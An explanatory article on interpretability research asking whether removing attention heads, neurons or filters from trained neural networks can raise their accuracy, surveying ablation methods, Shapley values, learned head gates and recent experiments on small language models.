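# Can removing the parts of a neural network that hurt its predictions make it more accurate?

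## What it means for part of a network to hurt its predictions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into a prediction through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Training gradually adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the predictions fit a large set of examples. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often delete one component, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a learned feature, and see what happens. Usually the predictions get slightly worse or barely change, but occasionally they improve. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, switched off at most three attention heads at a time in three small language models, without retraining, and measured higher accuracy on tests of arithmetic, programming and language.

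A component is detrimental if removing it improves the network's performance on a stated task and dataset. The task and dataset matter because "this part hurts the predictions" can mean that the part made one answer wrong or that the network would be better at nearly everything without it, and evidence for the first is hardly evidence for the second.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Inside, each token starts as a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and following the notation of Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, layer $l$ does this:

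$$h^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}(h^{(l)})$$

The running sum $x$ is the residual stream. Each component computes its output from the sum so far and adds it to the sum. We can therefore remove a single component by dropping its term, and the rest of the network still runs.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. For each position in the text, a head calculates a weight for each of the other positions available to it, then copies a weighted mixture of their information. The term $\mathrm{FFN}$ (for feed-forward network) is the combined output of the layer's neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at one position, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still like because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers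 with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

After the last layer, the model compares the finished sum with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Accuracy is a cruder measure that counts how often the top-scoring answer is right.

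Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and many of its terms are negative. Oskin added up these terms in eighteen models, counting each neuron and each attention-head channel separately. The contributions that lowered the logit of the token the model went on to predict came to a median of seven times the net total. This is a single-author preprint, but it takes only arithmetic to show that components routinely lower the logit of the model's favoured answer. A component that does so isn't necessarily harmful, because the favoured answer may be wrong.

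### Taking a component out

Ablation means replacing a component's output with another value and running the network again. Choosing that value is awkward because a transformer has no setting that means "this component is absent". Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

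A head's output can be split into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that adds the same large vector for every input will therefore look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their averages raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, a sign that those outputs hardly depended on the input.

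Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can do damage. One is deletion, the loss of the information that the component supplied. The other is what they call spoofing, where the replacement value carries information of its own, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage ("optimal ablation") and compared it with the usual methods. Spoofing accounted for most of the damage that the usual methods measured on a test where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation.

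How much the choice of replacement value matters varies with the experiment. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, disabled a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% when they replaced the activations with means, to 48.0% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with resampled values (which they drew from random or machine-generated text, a harsh version of the method). Oskin found that the choice made little difference when he removed the components that contributed most to a prediction. The prediction changed in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases under zero, mean and resample ablation. When he instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. Zeros preserved the prediction most often because they also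 removed all the contributions that had pushed against the answer.

Spoofing mostly adds damage, so a rough ablation can hide a detrimental component. But the inserted value can also raise accuracy by chance. On a yes/no test where most of the right answers are "yes", anything that nudges the model towards "yes" will raise accuracy, whatever the removed component was doing. A gain that appears under several kinds of ablation is therefore stronger evidence that the component was detrimental than a gain that appears only when its output is replaced with zeros.

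Ablation also measures the whole network's response, since later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. In Oskin's tests, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of what the removed terms had contributed, because later components made up the rest, an effect called self-repair.

### The signed effect

The signed effect of a component $c$ is the performance of the network with it minus the performance without it:

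$$E(c) = P(\text{with } c) - P(\text{without } c)$$

where higher $P$ is better. A positive value means that the component helps, and a negative value that it is detrimental. (Nguyen and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that their gains are positive numbers.) The performance $P$ has to refer to the right answers. That sounds too obvious to mention, yet much interpretability work measures something else. The main measure in Li and Janson, for instance, is how far the ablated model's output departs from the intact model's output. Under a measure like that every departure counts as damage, including the correction of a mistake, and no component can ever turn out to be detrimental.

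As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions. An answer counts as correct when the model gives the correct option a probability above one half.

| Questions | Probability of the right option, intact | Same, component removed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | right both times |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.05 | broken |
| 7–8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | corrected |
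| 9–10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | wrong both times |

The intact model gets six questions right and the ablated model gets seven. Accuracy rises by ten points, so the signed effect is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The component is therefore detrimental on this task under the definition, even though the intact model got question 6 right only because of it.

Removing part of a real network can correct some predictions and make others wrong. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that ablating six heads in a classifier lost 257 correct positive classifications and gained 50 correct negative ones. Compressing a trained model can also change individual answers between right and wrong while accuracy stays about the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons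 between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

"This component hurts the network's predictions" might mean that it hurts them on one input, on average on one task (as in the table), or on nearly all inputs, whatever the task.

The claim about a single input is close to trivial. Thousands of components add to every logit, so when the model gets a question wrong, some of them are bound to have raised the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's. The claim about a task average is the weak form of the hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues make this claim, calling a set of heads beneficial to remove if removing it raises accuracy on a given task's test set. Under the strong form, which is about nearly all inputs, some parts of the network are simply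 bad, and deleting them once would make the model better for every purpose.

The strong form would be surprising to find in a well-trained network. If a component raised the loss on nearly every training input, turning its output down a little should usually lower the average loss. Training can do this by shrinking a few weights, so it should have done so already. The strong form could still occur, because the loss might rise before it falls as one turns the component down, real training stops short of an optimum, and the inputs of interest may look nothing like the training data.

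The weak form is less surprising, and a toy model from Nguyen and colleagues shows why. A small attention model learns two tasks at once, with input variables that are each +1 or −1 at random. On task A the correct output is $bV$, and a second variable, $U$, is present but irrelevant. On task B the correct output is $aU + cW$. The model has to use the same coefficient for $U$ on both tasks, although the right coefficient is 0 on A and $a$ on B. The best compromise is $a/2$. If $a = 2$, the coefficient is 1 and the squared error is 1 on each task. Deleting the part of the model that handles $U$ reduces the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4, so the average error rises from 1 to 2. The deletion improves task A even though training had found the best coefficient for the two tasks together.

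Nguyen and colleagues add a proof that, in their simplified model, ordinary gradient descent from small random starting weights concentrates the conflicting feature in particular heads, which can then be deleted. They say that this is one possible mechanism and that it does not explain the gains they measured in real language models.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers. In one such model, ablating the neurons associated with harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Those neurons are detrimental if one looks only at helpfulness, even though they improve the model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks.

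### Accuracy against loss

The most important flaw in the argument about training is that training lowers the loss, while the gains researchers report are mostly in accuracy.

Across the ten questions, removing the component raised accuracy by ten points but also raised the average loss from 0.49 to 0.71. Correcting questions 7 and 8 lowered the total loss by only 0.20 each, because the probability of the correct answer moved from just under one half to just over it. The new error on question 6 raised the total by 2.64, because the ablated model gives the correct answer there a very low probability, and the logarithmic loss rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

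In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that deleting parts of a model's weight matrices can raise both its accuracy and its loss. The language model Llama 2 went from 50.5% to 56.2% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while its loss rose from 0.95 to 1.04. An older model, RoBERTa, went from 64.5% to 72.5% accuracy at predicting people's professions from short biographies, while its loss rose from 4.91 to 6.44. In most of their other comparisons, loss fell as accuracy rose.

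The settings that minimize a network's loss may not maximize its accuracy. *EXACT* (2022) constructs a tiny classifier with one weight and one bias whose accuracy is 60% at the exact minimum of the usual loss, although other settings of the same two numbers reach 80%. A change to such a network can therefore raise its accuracy on the training data even if training succeeded in minimizing the loss. The higher loss may not matter if only the top answer counts, but it does matter if anyone relies on the probabilities.

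### Unused parts and harmful parts

Pruning, the permanent removal of components or weights, is much older than the search for detrimental parts and usually has a different aim. An engineer who prunes to compress a network looks for components with a signed effect near zero, because deleting them saves memory and computation without changing accuracy. Sharma and colleagues note that networks can often lose well over 90% of their weights this way without significant degradation. A detrimental component has a negative effect, so deleting it should raise accuracy. Finding that a model performs just as well without half of its heads is therefore evidence that it has more heads than it needs, but doesn't show that any head was doing harm.

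An effect near zero can also be misleading, because another component may do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes such a case, in which removing either component changes little but removing both changes a lot. A component's effect, including a negative one, depends on which other components are still in place.

The two aims also differ in how much they remove. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by estimated Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among components) and zeroes those with extreme scores. Zeroing a few heads raised accuracy, measured as wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost, but zeroing too many made performance collapse. In a model with 7 billion weights, the collapse came at about 200 heads on one task and 400 on another.

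### Attribution as a shortcut

Testing every component by ablation takes at least one run of the network per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. An attribution score instead estimates the effect of an ablation. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if a component's output changed by a tiny amount. Multiplying that rate by the difference between the replacement value and the actual output gives a straight-line estimate of the ablation's effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce this estimate for every component at once. The estimate fails where the true curve bends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of a function that changes by 0.993 over an interval but has a slope of only 0.034 at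 the end, so the gradient there almost entirely misses the effect. Integrated gradients, which average the slope over the interval, are one way to fix this. The errors can also be large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares scores for the connections between components with measured effects and finds a fairly weak correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. Kramár and colleagues use the scores only to draw up a shortlist, which they then check by intervening on the components directly. They also take absolute values because they want to know which components matter in either direction, whereas a search for detrimental components has to keep the sign.

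## Scoring heads and neurons alone and in combination

### Removing one head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a trained English-to-French translation model, without retraining it. They measured the effect with BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. The paper lists the results for the 96 heads that process the English sentence (6 layers of 16). Only 8 of those removals changed the score significantly. Four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points, and the other four lowered it.

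The gains are small, and some may be due to chance. At the threshold that Michel and colleagues used (p < 0.01), 96 independent tests would produce about one false positive, too few to account for eight results. But the tests weren't independent, because each compared an ablated model with the same intact model on the same sentences. Of the 96 removals, 71 raised BLEU at least slightly. It is more likely that the intact model's score on those sentences was a little low by chance, or that almost any small disturbance happened to raise BLEU, than that three quarters of the heads were harmful.

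The second model was BERT, an early language model that Michel and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further on one task) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some removals raised its accuracy too, but the paper doesn't report how many of those gains were significant. They then repeated the experiment on a second test set for each model, with a different kind of text. The correlation between the heads' effects on the two test sets was above 0.5, so the effects were not just noise. But that correlation covers all the heads, and those with large effects may account for most of it, so it doesn't show that the four gains in translation would recur.

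Newer models have a similar spread of effects. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a few heads in Llama-3 matter greatly for reasoning, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 have effects near zero. Removing a head occasionally increased the loss sharply on a few examples, which can distort an average, so the paper uses the median loss across examples. Without the median, its rankings of heads were less stable.

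### An importance score without a sign

To rank heads more cheaply, Michel and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They defined the head's importance as the average size of the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

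Without the absolute value, this would be an attribution score whose sign shows whether a head helps or hurts. If the derivative for a head is −0.2 on every example, turning that head up lowers the loss, so the head helps. If the derivative is +0.2 on every example, the head hurts. With the absolute value, both heads get an importance of 0.2. So does a head with −0.2 on half the examples and +0.2 on the other half, although its average effect is about zero.

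Michel and colleagues took the absolute value so that large effects in opposite directions on different examples would not cancel out. This makes sense for compression. By deleting the least important heads first, they could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance noticeably suffered. But a strongly harmful head also gets a high score, so the procedure removes it late.

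The gradient score also gave a better order for deletion than the measured effects of removing each head alone, even though the gradient only approximates those effects. The measured effects are exact only for the first deletion. After that, removing each remaining head may have a different effect.

### When one head's effect depends on another

The following invented accuracies are for a network with two heads, A and B, in two different situations.

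| Heads left in the network | Duplicate heads | Conflicting heads |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 80% | 80% |
| B only | 80% | 70% |
| A and B | 80% | 75% |

Removing either duplicate head leaves accuracy at 80%, so each has a signed effect of zero, but removing both costs 20 points.

The conflicting heads each help when the other is absent, but they work badly together. Removing B from the full network raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, so B is detrimental there. But if A is already gone, B is useful, and removing it lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%.

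Duplication can hide harmful heads as well as useful ones. If two heads push the network towards the same wrong answer, and either is enough to produce it, removing one changes nothing, but removing both raises accuracy. A search that starts by testing heads one at a time would miss them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own search has this limit, because it selects a pool of heads by their individual effects before testing small combinations. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed head, can also hide that head's effect.

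Interactions of this kind are common in real language models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looks at induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. The paper reports the effects of separately ablating a model's five strongest induction heads, the rest of the group those heads belong to, and the whole group. In four models, the first two effects added up to well over the third. This is what one would expect if the five heads and the rest carried out different steps of one process, since removing either step would already disrupt the process. If they were duplicates, ablating the whole group would have a larger effect than the other two ablations added together.

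Choosing heads jointly also gives different sets from choosing the heads with the largest individual effects. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that jointly chosen sets of heads influenced a model's output more than the top individual heads did. Only 44% of the heads chosen by either method were chosen by both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for heads whose removal makes a model produce the errors of people with language disorders. A search that sampled whole sets of heads and learned which heads the best sets had in common succeeded in 23 settings. One that removed heads one at a time, then combined the top heads within each layer, succeeded in 8. Neither paper was looking for gains in accuracy, but a search for detrimental heads also has to choose which heads to remove together.

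### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was meant for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all components and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are active. The value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the change in performance from adding $i$ to the components in $S$. The denominator is the number of sets the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the change over all sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. We get the same number if we switch on the components one at a time, measure how much performance changes when $i$ is switched on, and average that change over all possible orders.

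With two heads there are only two orders. For the conflicting heads, B adds 10 points if added first (60% to 70%) and subtracts 5 if added second (80% to 75%). Its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Head A adds 20 points if added first and 5 if added second, which averages 12.5. The two values sum to 15, the difference between the full network and one with neither head. The duplicate heads get 10 each, which correctly shows that they are useful, even though they looked worthless when removed one at a time.

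However, B's Shapley value is positive even though removing B from the full network raises accuracy. The components that hurt the full network are therefore not the same set as those with negative Shapley values, because the Shapley value also includes a component's effect in heavily damaged networks that nobody would use. Improving the network still requires deleting the chosen components together and measuring the result.

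Computing the formula exactly is infeasible for a real network, since 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made it practical to approximate Shapley values for image classifiers with thousands of filters (a filter is a neuron that detects one pattern at every position in an image). Ghorbani and Zou started from the full network and removed the filters one by one in random order, replacing each filter's output with its average and recording the change in performance. The mean of a filter's changes over many random orders approximates its Shapley value.

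Two shortcuts cut the computation this required by a factor of about a hundred. Ghorbani and Zou stopped each run once performance fell below a threshold and counted the remaining changes as zero. They also tracked a confidence interval for each filter's value and kept sampling only the filters whose intervals left it unclear whether they belonged in the top $k$.

### Repairing image classifiers

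Ghorbani and Zou applied this first to a network that classified faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on photographs of celebrities like those in its training data, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in PPB, a dataset with equal numbers of people from four groups defined by gender and race. They scored each of the network's 2,976 filters by its contribution to accuracy on PPB and removed those with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly. Choosing filters with a gradient-based method raised average accuracy on PPB to only 88.7% and required removing 105 filters, many more than the Shapley method.

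This is one of the larger gains in accuracy from deleting parts of a network. The filters hurt accuracy on faces unlike most of the training data but helped slightly on the training distribution, as one would expect after training. The main text doesn't describe separate sets of PPB faces for choosing the filters and measuring the gain. If the same faces were used for both, the figures are too favourable. Ghorbani and Zou did use separate sets, of 25,000 images each, in their experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

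The second repair was against adversarial attacks, which alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but make a network misclassify it. The score was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images, so a high value meant a filter was harmful. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. It also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%, so as a group these filters helped the network classify ordinary images and were harmful only under attack.

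The protection was also limited. Ghorbani and Zou say an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack on the repaired network. For attacks built on other networks, without access to this one, the success rate fell by an average of 37%.

### Interfering heads in multilingual models

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the method to transformers specifically to find and remove harmful heads. Multilingual models tend to get worse at each language as they learn more of them. The usual explanation is that the languages compete for limited capacity. Held and Yang suspected that some heads specialize in patterns of particular languages and add noise when the model processes other languages. If so, removing those heads should help with the other languages.

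They fine-tuned two copies of XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples. One copy learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other learned to label each word's part of speech. For each language, they estimated the heads' Shapley values from 512 examples, deleted every head whose value was negative with high confidence, and tested the model on separate examples. They counted a head's contribution only in networks with at least half the heads still active. This makes the estimates less like true Shapley values but closer to a head's effect in a nearly complete network, which is what matters for removal.

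On the sentence task, deleting between 4 and 9 heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average, and the gain was significant in 12. Chinese gained most (3.78 points) and Swahili least (0.37). Deleting the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in nearly every language. Deleting heads chosen by the unsigned gradient score of Michel and colleagues barely changed accuracy in most languages, although it did as well as the Shapley method on Hindi and Chinese. This is better evidence than the single removals of 2019, because the researchers chose the heads on one set of examples and measured the gain on another, and because random deletion usually lowered accuracy.

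The part-of-speech results are more mixed. In 7 of 13 languages, no head had a reliably negative value, so there was nothing to delete. Accuracy in the other six rose by 3.4 points on average, but by only 1.6 points without Chinese, where deleting 18 heads raised it from 50.2% to 62.6%. Deleting 18 random heads also raised accuracy in Chinese, to 55.3%, so roughly two fifths of the gain there did not depend on which heads were deleted.

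The fifth head in layer 6 had a strongly negative value for 14 languages on the sentence task but a positive value for Swahili. In one Swahili example, it linked the endings of two forms of the verb "to live". Held and Yang suggest that it picks up an infrequent Swahili pattern and mostly adds noise in other languages. When they chose heads from English data alone and deleted them for every language, most languages gained about as much as before, while Swahili accuracy fell from 63.4% to 63.3%. On the part-of-speech task, the English model had no negative heads, so choosing heads from English data could not help the languages that could have gained from deletion.

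The method took several days on one graphics card and about a hundred times as much computation as the gradient score. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) reuses the method with a slightly different stopping rule: it stops sampling for a head as soon as that head's confidence interval is entirely above or entirely below zero.

### Learning a gate for every head

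*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns a setting for every head at the same time, instead of trying out combinations. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to make the right text more probable. This takes minutes even for a model with billions of weights, because each head adds only one number to learn.

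The difficulty is that a gate can end up near 1 either because the task needs the head or because the head makes no difference and nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in stages. They first fit them on the task alone, which gives a common starting point. From there they fit them twice more with an added term that pushes every gate gently in one direction. The quantity they minimize is

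$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the right text, $G_h$ the gate of head $h$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ a function that increases with the gate. With $\lambda$ above zero the second term pushes gates towards 1, and the result is a set of gates called $G^+$. With $\lambda$ below zero it pushes them towards 0, and the result is $G^-$. Nam and colleagues limit the size of the push so that it moves a gate only if the task hardly cares where the gate is.

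| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A head is facilitating if it stays on despite pressure to switch off, and interfering if it stays off despite pressure to switch on. A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$ is mostly on when pushed on and mostly off when pushed off, so it scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 each for facilitation and interference.

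Nam and colleagues tested these labels by ablation in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. With the $G^+$ gates in place, they worked down the list of heads in order of score, comparing each head fully on with it fully off. Removing facilitating heads made the right text less probable, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made the right text more probable until no interfering heads were left. The labels therefore predict the effect of removing heads from the gated network, but not necessarily the effect of deleting one head from the original network, where all the other interfering heads are still fully on. They also measured log-probability, not accuracy.

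*Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han et al., 2025) describes a related method that switches heads on and off to find groups that depend on one another and are crucial for a task. Suppressing heads outside the group could improve performance on the task.

### Whether the same heads interfere every time

If some heads were simply bad for a task, repeated fits should identify the same ones each time. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each of the four models on each of three tasks, with different random seeds, and counted the heads that scored at least 0.5. The ranges below are across models.

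| Task | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

At most 1.3% of heads interfered in every fit, while up to 59% interfered in at least one. The counts of heads that interfered at least once may include a good deal of noise, because a head with a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by luck in each fit would have a 65% chance of crossing it at least once in ten fits. The counts of heads that interfered in every fit leave out even a head that interfered in nine fits out of ten. Still, up to 38% of heads facilitated in every fit in the mathematics results, which shows that the method can find consistent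 roles where they exist and that interfering heads are much less consistent than facilitating ones.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. In the two-head example, head B would count as interfering when A's gate is open and facilitating when it is closed. They also conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Different fits select different sets.

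The mix of roles varied across tasks. Averaged over the models, 53% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in mathematics, compared with 26% in syntax and 27% in common sense, where most heads were irrelevant. For a given task, the mix was nearly constant across models, with correlations averaging 0.99. A head in a 1-billion-weight model has no counterpart in an 8-billion-weight one, so these correlations appear to compare how many heads get each score. They don't show whether any particular head keeps its role.

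The effect of the gates can depend even on how the prompt is worded, so testing with one kind of prompt can miss damage that appears with another. In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to preserve a model's performance when the prompt gave examples of a task, and to destroy it when the prompt gave a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples, and from 98% to 0% with an instruction.

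Held and Yang, by contrast, got the same set of negative heads in three separate runs. This is partly because a Shapley value averages a head's effect over many combinations of heads, so repeated estimates should converge, whereas each gating fit finds one combination that works. A head can therefore have a reliably negative average effect and still be useful in some of the combinations averaged. The models also differ, and Held and Yang did three runs rather than ten.

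## Removing up to three attention heads from small language models

Held and Yang needed days of computation to find harmful heads in one multilingual model. In a 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues used a much simpler method, which was to remove heads from small language models, keep the removals that helped most, and check them on new questions. They used three models with about 3 billion weights each: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672 heads, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which have 576 each.

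### The two-stage search

The search works on one task at a time, using a discovery set of examples from that task. It first zeroes each head by itself and ranks the heads by how much accuracy rises. If two heads tie, the one whose removal turns fewer right answers wrong ranks higher. The search then tests every pair and triple of the top ten heads. The 10 single heads, 45 pairs and 120 triples make 175 candidates. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best candidate on the discovery set, then measured its effect on a held-out set.

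For a model with 576 heads, this takes 741 runs over the discovery set. Testing every possible set of up to three heads would take nearly 32 million.

| Task | What the model has to do | Discovery examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Short calculations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 2,000 | 3,270 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a description | 2,000 | 10,042 |
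| MBPP | Write short Python programs | 374 | 500 |

The search has to return at least one head even if no removal helped on the discovery set, so it could easily have produced losses on the held-out set. It produced none:

| Model | Task | Intact | Heads removed | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% | 13.10 | 44.26% |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% | 84.92% | 2.35 | 13.51% |
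| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% | 77.05% | 1.29 | 5.34% |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% | 52.00% | 1.60 | 3.23% |
| Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic | 89.50% | 90.90% | 1.40 | 13.33% |
| Qwen2.5 | BoolQ | 80.21% | 82.35% | 2.14 | 10.82% |
| Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.02% | 76.66% | 1.63 | 6.54% |
| Qwen2.5 | MBPP | 60.40% | 62.20% | 1.80 | 4.55% |
| Llama-3.2 | Arithmetic | 68.00% | 74.30% | 6.30 | 19.69% |
| Llama-3.2 | BoolQ | 78.72% | 81.25% | 2.54 | 11.93% |
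| Llama-3.2 | HellaSwag | 71.64% | 73.78% | 2.14 | 7.55% |
| Llama-3.2 | MBPP | 47.80% | 53.00% | 5.20 | 9.96% |

### How good the evidence is

It seems very likely that removing a few heads raises accuracy on these tasks, usually by one to three points. Held-out accuracy rose in all twelve cases. If the removals had only changed some answers at random, each would have been about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, and twelve gains out of twelve would happen about once in 4,000 tries, assuming the cases are independent. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the heads on different examples, so the gains can't come from picking, among many sets, one that happened to suit the held-out questions.

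Some of the individual gains could still be luck. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on MBPP amounts to 8 programs out of 500. That is good evidence of an improvement if the removal corrected 8 programs and broke none, but it could easily be chance if the removal corrected 38 and broke 30. The paper reports only the net change on the held-out sets, so we can't tell which is closer to what happened. SmolLM3's 1.29-point gain on HellaSwag is firmer evidence, because the held-out set is twenty times larger and the gain amounts to about 130 questions. Even if the removal had changed a tenth of all the answers, chance would typically produce a net difference of only about 32.

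The 13-point gain in arithmetic is far larger than the other gains, but it may partly recover an ability that SmolLM3 already shows when it reasons in writing. Nguyen and colleagues switched off the model's thinking mode and report no result with it on.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that a beneficial removal exists for every model and task. They also say they haven't properly tested whether the search would select the same heads or produce similar gains with a different discovery sample. Because the search can miss heads that help only when removed together, a failed search wouldn't prove that no beneficial set exists. Measuring the effect of removing a head also doesn't show what the head was computing.

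### Searching for the heads that a task needs

An earlier paper from the same group, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), looked for heads that help a model perform particular tasks. It found that zeroing as few as five heads could degrade performance on a task by up to 60%, while leaving performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. This held for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Removing a few heads can therefore hurt performance far more than removing any few heads improved it in the later experiments, as one would expect in a trained network.

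Bair and colleagues found these heads without removing any of them individually. They switched off many random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted the equation

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the measured accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, and $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros showing which heads were off in each run. The unknown $x$ is the effect of removing each head, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The fitting method, called the Lasso, penalizes non-zero effects, so most heads get an effect of exactly zero. This method identified important heads with up to 50 times fewer runs than testing heads one by one.

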